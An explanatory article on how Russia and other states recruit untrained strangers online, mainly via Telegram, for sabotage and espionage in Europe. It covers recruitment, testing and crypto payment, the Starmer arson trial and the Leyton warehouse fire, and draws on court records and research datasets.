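# Remote online recruitment of disposable agents for sabotage and espionage

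## What is a disposable agent, and why did states start hiring strangers online?

Security officials and researchers use the term "disposable agent" for an untrained person whom a state service hires for one or a few hostile tasks, and whose arrest the service is willing to accept. Typically, someone short of money answers an offer on the messaging app Telegram, sets fire to a warehouse or films a railway line for a few hundred or a few thousand euros, and never meets the person who pays. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused Russia of hiring people this way across the continent. The Kremlin denies it. Russia accuses Ukraine of doing the same, and Western governments accuse Iran and China of recruiting strangers online as well.

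### Terms and services

EU law has no single definition of sabotage. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI that draws on a November 2025 workshop of police, academics and journalists, defines it broadly as deliberate hostile acts meant to weaken a state's security, infrastructure or social cohesion. This covers arson and attempted bombings, but also vandalism staged to inflame a political quarrel, and preparatory work such as photographing a supply route or carrying cash. The breadth matters for anyone counting incidents, because a total may include both photography and arson. Espionage is the gathering of secret or sensitive information for a foreign state. It overlaps with sabotage when someone scouts a target before an attack.

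The sponsor is the state service, or state-linked group, that wants the task done. The handler gives instructions and arranges payment, usually from abroad and under a pseudonym. An intermediary passes tasks or money from the handler to the recruit, or hires other people. The recruit is whoever accepts the task, and an unwitting recruit does not know the work serves a foreign state. "Proxy" is the broadest term and covers any person or group, including a criminal gang, that acts for a state but is not part of its own services. A long chain of such people gives the sponsor deniability, meaning it can reject responsibility because proof of its role is missing or contested. Attribution means establishing, in public or in court, which state ordered the act.

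Five organisations come up repeatedly. The GRU (sometimes abbreviated GU) is Russia's military intelligence service. Britain sanctioned three of its units and 18 people tied to it in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *Here’s How Russia’s Covert War Could Undermine its Own Goals*. The FSB (Federal Security Service) is the main successor to the Soviet KGB. The Wagner group was the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary company, and its staff seem to have found new work. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on Western intelligence officials, that men who once signed up fighters in poor Russian regions now look for Europeans in financial trouble. The SBU is Ukraine's security service. Iran's Revolutionary Guards are a branch of its armed forces, separate from the regular army, with their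 own arm for operations abroad.

### What changed after February 2022

Before the invasion of Ukraine, a Russian intelligence officer in Europe often worked from an embassy under diplomatic cover, with a diplomat's job title. A host country cannot prosecute or jail a diplomat for spying; it can only declare the person unwelcome and expel them (Riehle 2023, *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*). An officer with that protection could meet potential recruits, judge them over months and train the good ones. But each officer could manage only three to five contacts at a time, according to *Member States Seek to Unmask Russian Espionage in the EU*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

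Kevin Riehle, a lecturer at Brunel University London who spent three decades in the US government, much of it in counterintelligence, found that 34 countries expelled over 700 Russian officials between February 2022 and late 2023. He counted a little over 1,500 expulsions of Soviet officials from 1946 to 1991, with a peak of about 200 in 1983, so Moscow lost nearly half as many people in under two years as in the whole Cold War.

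Not all of the Russian officials expelled from Europe were spies. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in November 2022 that his agency judged 400 of the 600 expelled that year to be spies (Egypt Independent, *MI5 chief says Russian spying in Europe has been dealt "significant strategic" blow*). By October 2024 he put the total expelled above 750 and called "a great majority" of them spies (BBC, *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *700 Expelled "Diplomats" and 130 New Cases* (2025) counts roughly 700 expelled officials and classifies them all as intelligence officers, which is probably an overstatement. If each of McCallum's 400 had run three to five contacts, the expulsions would have left 1,200 to 2,000 people without a handler they could meet. The real number must be lower, since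 some of those officers will have had no contacts.

Russia could not simply send replacements, because Britain and its allies refused visas to people they took for spies. Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, also grew. MI5's investigations of threats from states rose by 48 percent in the year to October 2024, and *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025) reported a further 35 percent rise in the number of people under investigation a year later. Those figures cover every hostile state and reflect MI5's own effort as well as its opponents' activity.

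In an interview for Lux Capital's *How Russia is bringing the cost of global sabotage to zero*, Daniela Richterova, who studies intelligence history at King's College London, describes the older arrangement as a pyramid that has lost its top. A case officer in Brussels, Paris or London ran the operation through one or more "illegals" (officers living under false identities without diplomatic protection), who in turn used a range of local agents. When case officers are expelled, either the illegals take over or somebody has to manage the agents from a distance.

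Telegram made it practical to recruit people from a distance. It combines public channels, where anyone can read and comment, with private chats, so an intelligence service can see who shows sympathy and then write to them. German intelligence chiefs told parliament in October 2025 that Russian services do this, and Urbancik (2025) reports their warning that even a "like" can draw attention. Recruiters also advertise. The Insider reports that the news outlet Vot Tak has counted more than 20 million adverts with concealed offers of sabotage in job-search chats since the start of 2026. This figure counts postings, not separate jobs.

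Cryptocurrency, digital money that passes between online wallets without a bank, let states pay recruits whom no officer could meet. According to experts RUSI consulted, it is attractive in these cases more because anyone can easily start using it without an identity check than because of its anonymity.

Western officials tend to attribute most of the change to the expulsions. The expulsions explain why Russia in particular turned to strangers so abruptly, since Telegram and cryptocurrency both existed well before 2022. They don't explain why other states also hire this way, since nobody expelled hundreds of Iranian or Ukrainian officers from Europe. Richterova argues that a state at war also accepts risks it would refuse in peacetime, and she doubts that Western services would stay so cautious if they were fighting a war.

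### The "gig economy" thesis

*Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era* (Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues, 2024) gave the new method its best-known name. It argues that Russia now hires saboteurs much as a delivery company hires drivers, for short jobs, from a large online workforce to which it owes nothing afterwards. Their summary for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) describes how this affects recruitment, cost and scale. Soviet-bloc services also gave dangerous jobs to outsiders, often nationals of third countries, but officers picked these "agents-saboteurs" in person for courage and reliability, and trained them. The time and money spent on training limited how many a service could use. A service that skips training can hire more people, faster, from a wider pool, and loses little when the police arrest one.

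States that recruit this way give up competence. Richterova told Lux Capital that recruits often do not know what a task requires, and she thinks this is why police have caught so many. Her example is a man from Latin America who allegedly tried to burn buses at a Prague depot without knowing the place. She was relying on press and government reports and expected trials to supply better evidence. Some trials have since ended in convictions in Britain, Poland and Lithuania.

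The comparison with gig work fails in at least one respect. A delivery platform has to pay its drivers or they leave, but sponsors can apparently cheat their recruits and still find more, at least for now. Participants in RUSI's workshop said that saboteurs often do not receive the promised sum, and the 18-year-old convicted of the 2024 arson at an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000.

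### The case for Soviet continuity

Riehle (2025) argues in *Lessons from History about Russian Sabotage* that the talk of a new era is mistaken, based on a distinction in Soviet planning. Moscow ran disinformation constantly, in peace and war, but reserved physical sabotage, or "special actions", for the "special period" of high tension just before open war. Until then, a KGB unit named Department V collected target files and lined up people who could act on command. Files copied by the defector Vasili Mitrokhin include a 1963 plan against a Baghdad power station, for which a local agent had to find suitable saboteurs, and detailed surveys of a satellite ground station north of Tokyo. Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer who defected in London in 1971, described a plan to flood the London Underground.

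Riehle reasons that if Russia is now carrying out sabotage in Europe, its leaders must believe the special period with NATO has arrived, and they will be less restrained than Western governments assume.

Riehle also finds untrained recruits in the historical record. Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1937, told British interrogators of plans to have untrained workers make faulty goods or slow the production line. Riehle compares them to the people Poland arrested in 2023 for placing cameras along railway lines. In his view, messaging apps now do what radio sets did in the Cold War, when agents were told to buy a particular model and listen.

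The weakest part of the argument is the inference about what Russian leaders believe. It assumes they apply a threshold known mostly from documents of the 1960s, and Riehle himself says the record grows unclear after Lyalin's defection. He also concedes that today's attacks are far smaller than the ones the KGB planned and are mostly aimed at supplies for Ukraine. Krivitsky's saboteurs already worked in the target factories, whereas a Telegram recruit may have no connection with the target, or with Russia, before the first message.

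The two camps disagree less about what is old than their titles suggest. Richterova's research in Czechoslovak archives found about a dozen sabotage plans, prepared with the KGB and ready by the mid-1960s, and she accepts that today's choice of countries and targets resembles them. Neither she nor Riehle has good evidence that the Soviet bloc carried out such plans in the West. The campaign's oldest part is therefore its choice of targets, though attacking them is among its newest. Riehle is right that handling untrained people from a distance has a long history. The gig-economy thesis is stronger on speed, price and numbers. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, supports it on those points, describing a move since 2022 from precise operations to a strategy of quantity that departs from KGB practice.

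### Is "disposable" the right word?

Riehle also objects to the label "disposable." In The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), he argues that Soviet services never recruited people intending to lose them, because every arrest alerts the other side. They gave new recruits small tasks and moved the successful ones to harder work, a practice known as escalation. He thinks Russian services still hope to develop recruits this way, and that the label leads investigators to overlook those who are moving up. His example is Dylan Earl, the British man who led the arson of an east London warehouse holding satellite equipment for Ukraine and then planned further attacks.

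The best numbers partly support him. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 people involved in such operations and found that more than a third took part in several, and over a quarter operated in more than one country. An earlier version of the study, *Russia’s disposable agents*, used the contested word "disposable"; the published article uses "low-level" instead. But up to two thirds of the 145 are known to have taken part in only one operation, though arrests may have stopped some of them from taking part in more. The data cannot show what the sponsors intended.

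Richterova reads the intention differently. She says the service does not much care if the police arrest half of the recruits, since the recruits know nothing and cost little. Both readings can be true of the same person, because a handler may hope that a recruit will improve and still do nothing to protect them. The word "disposable" is accurate in the sense that the service tolerates losing recruits, but it misleads if it implies that each recruit serves only once.

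### From a stranger to a hired gang

Cases differ most in how far removed the sponsor is from the person who acts. In the most remote cases, nobody meets in person. Workshop participants who posed as candidates on Telegram told RUSI that recruiters asked only for a passport copy or basic details and then offered a list of tasks. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, reporters showed a chat with a Telegram account called "Privet Bot" to five security agencies, and four said it closely resembled cases they had handled. A German security source told the reporters such agents are "cheap, fast and safe".

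Many cases that begin with online recruitment do not stay remote. Earl attracted attention on pro-Russian channels, and Riehle thinks the GRU contacted him while posing as Wagner. Earl then recruited other men himself, so their recruiter was an accomplice in Britain, even if his own was abroad.

Some recruits are first approached by someone they already know, or by a service that has used them before. After the explosion on a Polish railway line in November 2025, which Warsaw blamed on Russian intelligence, ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, noted that one of the alleged perpetrators reportedly had a longer-standing relationship with Russian services and had taken part in a failed attack on a Ukrainian factory. Groups that work for a sponsor over months or years are called retained networks. The best-known British example is the Bulgarian spy ring directed by the fugitive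 Jan Marsalek, which operated from a guesthouse in Great Yarmouth, on the English coast.

At the far end of the range, the sponsor hires a criminal gang with its own members, weapons and discipline. MI5 chief Ken McCallum said in October 2024 that Russia and Iran recruit criminals to "do their dirty work", and counted 20 Iranian-backed plots in Britain since 2022, according to ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*. A gang needs less instruction than a stranger, but it has other customers and its own interests.

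Schuurman's network analysis suggests that more people fall in the middle of this range than the image of the lone stranger implies. The Russian networks he mapped are hierarchical, with officers working through handlers and intermediaries and the parts kept separate. Officers sometimes contacted recruits directly, however, and some of those contacts have come to light.

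## How is a stranger recruited, tested and paid without a meeting?

A handler abroad who never meets a recruit needs to know whether the person is real, will break the law when told to, and has done what they claim. Handlers learn most of this by assigning tasks and asking for video of them. They usually post an advertisement, set a small trial task, ask for proof of completion, set a more serious task, pay or promise to pay, and then stop replying. Some handlers skip stages.

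### The advertisement and the first questions

Some adverts are open about the work. In the year before September 2024, the Telegram account "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot" in Russian) appeared in at least eight adverts on Grey Zone, a channel with 550,000 subscribers and ties to the Wagner group. Similar adverts ran on Facebook, the Russian network VKontakte and the gaming platform Steam. One from July 2024 included clips of industrial fires in Romania, supposedly set by saboteurs, but OCCRP found that the clips showed earlier, unrelated accidents.

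Three days later a reporter wrote to the account as "Valeri Ivanov", a fictional 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor. Automated menus asked for his language and country, and then a person seems to have taken over. The recruiter asked for his name, date and place of birth, location and an identity document, and continued after receiving a forged scan. The recruiter also asked about military service and weapons, whether Ivanov had ever killed anyone or committed a crime, and whether he worked alone. The recruiter thought it a pity that he did, because a group can do more.

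A Telegram "bot" is any account with some automated functions, and it need not use artificial intelligence. Sky News' *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was ‘groomed’ by Russian chatbot* reports a claim made at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, that a chatbot run by Wagner "groomed" Dylan Earl, who led the 2024 warehouse arson in east London. Even if the account was a bot, a person may have done the persuading.

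A handler learns from these first questions where someone lives, what they say they can do and how they react to the mention of violence, but he confirms none of it. The recruiters whom RUSI's workshop participants contacted did not verify identities either. The handler may therefore be writing to a journalist, as he was here, or to the police, but he risks little if he is abroad and uses a pseudonym. Indrek Kannik, who directs a defence research centre in Estonia, called the method "trash fishing", with few catches and hardly any expense.

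The recruit risks more than the recruiter, because the recruit has given a stranger their name, their address and written evidence that they asked for criminal work. Vitaliy Sova, a senior investigator in Ukraine's national police, told the BBC that recruiters offer young people easy money for something minor and blackmail those who later try to refuse.

Other adverts hide the purpose, which attracts more people, but many drop out once they understand the job. A Facebook account in the name of "Michael John" offered two graffiti artists in Bristol a paid commission. Both refused when they learned that they would be painting Islamic texts on buildings without permission, including, for one of them, a Conservative club. The BBC traced the offer to a fake Islamic charity that it connects to the handler in the Starmer case. The only harm to him from the refusals was that two people could now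 describe the approach.

### Trial tasks, proof and escalation

Ivanov's trial task was to make a firebomb, practise with it in a forest and send a video. He would be paid in cryptocurrency, but only after a real mission. The video would have shown the recruiter whether Ivanov was obedient and competent. The recruiter could also have used it to threaten him, although nothing in the chat shows that this was the purpose.

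The recruiter then suggested fuel depots as targets. When Ivanov asked for an address, the recruiter told him to find one and make a proposal. This saves the handler effort but leaves an untrained stranger to decide what is worth attacking. The reporters ended the conversation there. OCCRP found no specific act of sabotage connected to the account, so the exchange is good evidence only of how recruiting begins.

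Film of the damage lets a handler who cannot see the target check that the job was done, but the recruit still has to commit the crime before being paid, with no guarantee of the money. The film can also serve as propaganda, and someone other than the attacker can take it. The morning after vandals paid by a fake far-right group attacked a mosque and a primary school in Leyton, east London, the Starmer handler posted in a jobs chat for Ukrainians, offering a "part time job" taking pictures of two buildings. Whoever took the job might not have known what the pictures were for. Recruits who do the damage risk police seizing their phones and finding the film, or the message they sent it in.

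Handlers test a recruit's reliability over time by assigning increasingly serious tasks. An analysis in The Moscow Times describes how this shows the handler who delivers while drawing the recruit further in. A handler who escalates slowly spends months on one person and so has more to lose if that person is arrested or refuses a task. Some recruiters skip this process. The Privet Bot recruiter went from a greeting to bringing up arson and murder in one conversation.

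### Payment

Graffiti might pay a few dollars and putting up a camera $400, according to participants in RUSI's workshop, while the largest offers, for crimes as grave as murder, reached $10,000. Rates are not fixed. The Privet Bot recruiter quoted $10,000 for a killing and the same for burning a tank, and said a civilian car was "not even a mission". One workshop participant said Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get.

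Handlers most often pay in cryptocurrency. RUSI describes the case of Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who received about $600 in Bitcoin in 2024 for reconnaissance in Poland. Investigators believe his handler worked for the FSB. The coins came from a mining pool, in which thousands of people combine their computing power and share the proceeds, so analysts could not tell who had supplied them. Pavan was staying in Denmark and had to travel to Poland to turn them into cash.

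In the other case, which a blockchain specialist attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs each received around $1,000 in USDT, a digital coin that tracks the dollar. All three payments came from one wallet, and analysts traced the money, probably to a broker in Ukraine who exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. Reusing a wallet is convenient for a handler, but one arrest can then lead investigators to other recruits. Neither handler used tools that disguise the source of payments, and the workshop concluded that Russia values speed above the safety of its agents.

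Sponsors still use cash, which couriers carry across borders and lawyers and other intermediaries pass on. Some sponsors have also moved money through the bank accounts of Europeans' acquaintances in Russia for withdrawal in the EU. Each method requires someone on the spot or a named account, which removes some of the protection sponsors get from working at a distance.

Some recruits are never paid. RUSI's paper mentions several such cases but gives no percentage. Any figure would be hard to interpret because it would come mostly from people who were caught. It would leave out recruits who were paid and escaped arrest, and an arrest can itself interrupt a payment that the handler meant to make. Police also have a reason to stress non-payment, since it may deter people. In the Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026), Helen Flanagan, who heads counter-terrorism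 policing in London, tells potential recruits that they will not get what they were promised.

A recruit who isn't paid can do very little about it, because they know the handler only by a username, while the handler has their real name and often their address. The handler can end the relationship by no longer replying.

### The Starmer fires

The fullest public record of remote recruitment, testing and payment comes from the Old Bailey trial of three men over fires in May 2025. The fires damaged two houses and destroyed a car, all linked to Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister.

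Roman Lavrynovych, a 20-year-old Ukrainian builder, was looking for work in a Telegram group for Ukrainians in London, where he wrote that he wanted "a job, any job". Davis (2026), in *The Starmer arson plot*, published by the anti-racist group HOPE not hate, reports that a user with the initials "EL" recruited him there in September 2024. Around that time, EL was advertising £500 for printing and putting up 40 leaflets, or £12.50 each. Messages that prosecutors later showed the jury mention £2 a poster. Lavrynovych saved EL's contact as "EL Money".

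The posters advertised Direct Action UK, supposedly a British far-right group. The BBC and HOPE not hate concluded that Russians ran it. The jobs then grew more serious, as the table shows. The prices come from the court notes in *Starmer Arson Plot Trial*, published by the small outlet VPNews, and from Lavrynovych's own evidence, reported in Nation.Cymru's *Starmer arson accused tells court he was offered £3,000* (2026).

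| Date | Task | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From autumn 2024 | Direct Action posters | £2 each | He sent photographs to EL |
| December 2024 | Graffiti on an Islamic community centre | £20 and materials | Done, by his own account |
| Before May 2025 | Blackening a car windscreen | £500 | Messages refer to such jobs |
| April 2025 | Anti-mosque posters in Southall, west London | Not reported | He says he refused |
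| 8 May 2025 | Burning Starmer's former car | £2,000 on a price list, £3,000 in his evidence | Car destroyed, no payment |
| 11 and 12 May 2025 | Fires at two houses | Not reported | Both set, no payment |

An online acquaintance warned him along the way that free cheese is found only in a mousetrap. Lavrynovych replied that nobody in England cared.

Lavrynovych told the court that he had turned down jobs without trouble until the one involving the car. He said he first refused the £3,000, and that El Money then threatened him, saying he knew where he lived. *Arson attacks on Starmer property plotted by Russian-speaking ‘El Money’*, by Pennink, Grandjean and Murphy-Johns, reports that the prosecution pointed to more than 300 messages over seven months, which it said showed that the two had a good working relationship and that Lavrynovych acted for money. The jury convicted him, and the judge,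 Neil Garnham, told him he was "easily bought" (Central Criminal Court, *Sentencing Remarks*, 2026).

It is less clear whether El Money had Starmer in mind from the start. VPNews reported that the two men began discussing the car and one of the houses seven months before the fires. If so, the posters may have been a test for a job already planned. The judge's account fits gradual escalation better, because he accepted that the plan developed with El Money's requests and that nobody intended three arsons at the outset.

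Stanislav Carpiuc, a Romanian citizen born in Ukraine, did not want to take part in the car fire himself but introduced Lavrynovych to Petro Pochynok. The judge found that Pochynok had agreed to help without knowing what the job was. Lavrynovych set the car on fire and handed him the phone, and Pochynok filmed for two seconds before running away. The car, worth about £17,500, was a total loss, but El Money complained about the video and sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more. By then someone had moved the car, and El Money did not pay.

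Lavrynovych filmed the next fire himself. A resident escaped onto the roof. The following night Lavrynovych set fire to the front door of the house in Kentish Town that Starmer still owned, while the prime minister's sister-in-law and her nine-year-old daughter were upstairs. Nobody was injured.

After one of the fires, El Money complained that it was "all dead quiet so far - not a single article". When coverage appeared, he wrote that Lavrynovych would now receive his cryptocurrency. The Moscow Times takes this to mean that payment depended on publicity as well as on the fire.

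El Money waited until after the last fire to tell Lavrynovych that he had attacked the home of "a very high-ranking person". He told him to destroy evidence and leave London, and promised him money for a week, a new phone and, if police detained him, a lawyer once he gave the code word "geranium". He also gave Lavrynovych a phrase for resuming contact a week later. The Moscow Times thinks the phrase was a way to check whether Lavrynovych was still free or police had his phone, and that El Money did not want to lose a recruit who had proved compliant. This partly supports Riehle's objection to the word "disposable", although El Money had hidden the target's importance, from which Lavrynovych could have judged how hard the police would look for him.

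Police arrested Lavrynovych within hours, on 13 May. They caught Carpiuc four days later in the departure lounge at Luton Airport, as he was about to fly to Romania. The court heard that Lavrynovych never received any money for the three fires.

On 15 June 2026 the jury convicted Lavrynovych and Carpiuc of conspiracy to commit arson and acquitted Pochynok. It also convicted Lavrynovych of two counts of arson, being reckless as to whether life was endangered, but cleared him of intending to endanger life. Four days later Garnham sentenced Lavrynovych to seven years and Carpiuc, who had never been promised more than £100, to two.

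### Who was "El Money"?

The trial did not identify El Money and was not meant to. Prosecutor Duncan Atkinson told jurors that identifying him was "no part of your considerations", according to Internazionale's *Mystery figure paid men to carry out arson attacks* (2026). The charges required an agreement to set fires and recklessness about life, and neither depended on who was paying. Garnham said only that Lavrynovych had been a pawn for "some unknown cause".

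Lavrynovych thought several people wrote the account's messages, because some were in Russian and some in Ukrainian, according to the BBC's *Starmer arson attacks accused did not intend to endanger life, court hears*.

Police officers have described the evidence differently. Flanagan told the BBC that her force could not establish El Money's identity or his employer. She said it had "no evidence to suggest that this was a state-backed threat", but that the purpose was clearly to attack the UK. Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation and retired in March 2026, said El Money was "likely to be in Russia" and used methods "very similar" to those of Russian intelligence, according to an Associated Press report carried by Global News. Both may be right, since Murphy was describing a resemblance and Flanagan was describing what police could show, though her wording leaves less room for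 suspicion.

A Financial Times investigation, reported in The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*, placed El Money in Russia. It drew on Telegram archives, cryptocurrency wallets, court evidence and interviews with Western officials. The newspaper described him as closely aligned with NoName057(16), a pro-Kremlin hacking group that the United States calls a Russian "state-sanctioned project".

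The BBC suggests that EL may be Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old whom it describes as a Russian diplomat, though it does not know for sure. His initials match, and the BBC found him in Direct Action's chat group. He had also taken a course with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media outlet under British sanctions. EL had boasted online that his father leaked him NATO documents after a posting in Europe, and Lyukshin's father had served at the Russian embassy in Denmark. Lyukshin did not respond to the BBC's questions, and the Russian embassy rejected any attempt to connect Russia or its foreign ministry with unlawful activities.

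HOPE not hate worked with the BBC on the same network and was more cautious. Davis identifies Lyukshin as the person behind a different alias, "Kaizeir", which was active in the Direct Action chat, and says that whoever ran the EL account may never be identified. He also found no provable link between Rybar's channels and Direct Action.

Fairly good evidence suggests that the operation ran from Russia. Direct Action's messages showed Moscow time and put the pound sign after the number, as Russian writers do, and EL praised Putin and offered Russian citizenship as a reward for arson in Ukraine. The evidence about who gave the orders is much weaker, because a patriotic hacker, a trainee diplomat and an intelligence officer could all leave the same traces on Telegram. Matching initials and membership of a chat group are not enough to identify one man as the person responsible.

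HOPE not hate says it reported Direct Action to counter-terrorism police in February 2025, three months before the fires, and heard nothing back. The BBC's sources say British and Ukrainian authorities have privately concluded that Russia was behind the attacks. The Home Office did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether the government planned to say so publicly.

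## Who takes the work, and how much do they know?

Like Roman Lavrynovych, many recruits are young, poor or far from home, but the group is more varied than his case suggests. ICCT and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, have compiled a dataset of 172 people who carried out or plotted attacks for Russia in Europe, slightly more than Schuurman studied.

### The ICCT dataset

ICCT's *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2025) covered 131 people who took part in incidents since early 2022 that ICCT's researchers could confidently attribute to Russia. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 more people. The number of incidents had reached 151 by February 2026.

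The dataset probably omits the most recent recruits, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. It also omits people who were never caught. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the perpetrators. The recruits in the dataset, whom investigators identified and linked to Russia, may therefore differ from those who got away.

About 95 percent of the 172 people had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Only one case involved officers of a Russian service, and nine more involved people with ties to a Russian service. About half of the 172 did not live in the country they attacked, and 44, about a quarter, had a criminal record.

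The available figures on age and sex come from the earlier research. Daly's summary for a Ukrainian outlet, *Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, reports that 93 percent of the first 131 were men, that the group ranged in age from 16 to 59, and that many of the women were partners of men already involved. Slides by the lead author, Rekawek (2025), in *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, give an average age of 30.

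ICCT found that about 90 percent of recruits acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group. The popular image of the "single-use" agent is of someone who acts alone and only once. ICCT's figure is strong evidence against the idea that recruits act alone, but it doesn't show whether they act only once. The figure may also be somewhat too high, since one arrest in a group can lead police to the others, while a person acting alone has no accomplice to give him away.

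### Five types of recruit

The researchers describe five types of recruit, and one person can belong to several. They call settled members of a diaspora the largest group. Travellers make up about half of the 172 recruits, and the other three types are the young, the convicted and the believers. Even without the diaspora group, the types add up to more than 172.

Twenty-five recruits were 21 or younger, and 11 of those were under 18. Many of the 25 were vulnerable, for example because they were Ukrainian refugees who had arrived without their parents and had no steady income. Recruiters approached them on TikTok and Telegram, lied about the work and reportedly presented some tasks as challenges in a game. Friends also got them involved.

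The "settled diaspora" type covers people with roots in a former Soviet state, most commonly Ukrainians who had fled the war. Most were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Refugees from areas that Russia now occupies often heard, perhaps through an app, from someone they had known before the war who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU.

ICCT groups criminals with football hooligans and "subversives". Their offences ranged from petty crime to murder. Twelve recruits belonged to hooligan circles, which handlers used for beatings and other assaults, and ten had links to the far right. Handlers also recruited in prisons, and Daly reports that someone coordinated an arson attack on a museum from a Latvian prison cell. Several people Russia had convicted or was seeking disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs.

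Twenty-six people, or 15 percent, had a clear pro-Kremlin stance. These "believers" usually lived in the country they attacked, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Most were still paid, often several thousand euros, and the researchers attribute these sums to their willingness to attempt harder attacks. Dieter S., for example, had fought for a pro-Russian militia in Donetsk and stayed in touch with his former commander. According to ICCT, he and two others planned attacks on NATO bases and railways in Germany.

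"Travellers" entered a country for the job and left straight afterwards. Most came from Moldova, Serbia, Bulgaria and other countries in Central, Eastern or Southern Europe, and earned a few hundred euros. Daly mentions Moldovans who accepted as little as $58. Colombians have recently joined them. ICCT does not yet know why, but notes that more Colombians are also fighting on both sides in Ukraine. The researchers think travelling makes capture less likely. If so, the true share of travellers is probably higher than half.

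### How much recruits know

Researchers disagree about how many recruits know their sponsor. According to Daly's summary, more than half of the first 131 recruits knew exactly whom they were working for. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Elite Spies to “Gig‑Economy” Operatives*, by one of the researchers behind the gig-economy thesis, describes recruits as often not knowing who their handlers are or what the mission is for. Both claims can be true, because a recruit can know that Russia is paying without knowing which service is involved or why it chose the target. Both are hard to check because recruits who are caught have a reason to claim ignorance.

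Some recruits do not know what the task is. In April 2024 an old acquaintance asked a Ukrainian refugee in Vilnius, called "Anna" in press reports, to collect a package for a friend. Adevărul's *„Noii agenți secreți” ai Rusiei poartă un război de sabotaj în Europa*, which relays American reporting, reports that a Telegram user named Warrior2Alpha directed her to a station locker and later asked for photographs of what was inside, a bag containing detonators.

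Anna then became suspicious because Warrior2Alpha's profile showed a pistol, what looked like a rocket and a Russian flag. She contacted her sister, whose friend in Ukrainian law enforcement alerted the Lithuanian authorities. Police replaced the bag's contents with harmless objects, had her return it and arrested the 17-year-old who collected it. He admitted to one arson and was on his way to Riga to commit another, according to Newsbomb's *Ρωσία*. Anna's suspicion stopped an attack, but she had not asked for the work or expected money for it, so a recruit who needs the fee may react differently to the same signs.

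Other recruits know that they are committing a crime but not for whom. Handlers can lie to them about the reason for the crime as well as about who they are. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group for setting fire to the target house, and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

The people connected to the warehouse arson in Leyton, east London, on 20 March 2024 ranged from men who knew nothing about the sponsor to one who had sought it out. The fullest account is in Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks at the Central Criminal Court in October 2025.

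Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicestershire, joined a Telegram channel called "AP WAGNER CHAT" in June 2023. It had 47 other members and carried pro-Russian propaganda in Russian. He was soon in contact with two profiles, Lucky Strike and Privet Bot, the name that OCCRP's reporter later wrote to. The CPS, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, says Earl himself contacted Wagner and offered to carry out missions. Four days before the fire, Privet Bot asked whether he could get into bank accounts holding money for Ukraine, and asked him to find like-minded people.

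On the day of the fire, Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, who worked at Gatwick Airport and needed money for ketamine. Reeves later told a probation officer that someone online had called the target a "bad person". Reeves recruited Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who was 19 and effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother.

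Only Earl is known to have had contact with the handler. His barrister said Earl never met the people he recruited, but from Reeves onwards the men found one another through friends, neighbours and family. Many of the groups in ICCT's dataset may have formed this way. Rekawek's slides also mention intermediaries whose task is to build networks.

Rose splashed petrol around the outside of the warehouse and lit it while Mensah livestreamed to Earl. A lorry driver in his cab beside the building tried to put the fire out. Flats above offices were five metres away. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million of damage.

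| Person, age at the time | Part in the fire | Knew of Wagner that night? | Money for the fire | Total custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, 20 | Organised it | Yes | Promised £9,000; says he received €5,000 | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves, 22 | Recruited Mensah | No, learned later | Says he was promised £8,000; Earl told him he would get nothing | 12 years |
| Nii Mensah, 21 | Recruited two others and filmed | No, learned later | Says he was offered £20,000; no evidence he received it | 9 years |
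| Jakeem Rose, 21 | Lit it | No | Not reported | 8 years, plus 10 months for a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena, 19 | Waited in the car | No | Not reported | 7 years |
| Ashton Evans, 19 | None, but knew of the plan | Apparently yes | None reported | 9 years |

If Reeves and Mensah are right, Earl's side promised the two of them £28,000 for a fire that was to earn Earl £9,000. Either somebody offered money that did not exist, or there was a larger budget that was not revealed in court, or the men exaggerated to probation officers. Most of these figures come from the defendants' own accounts.

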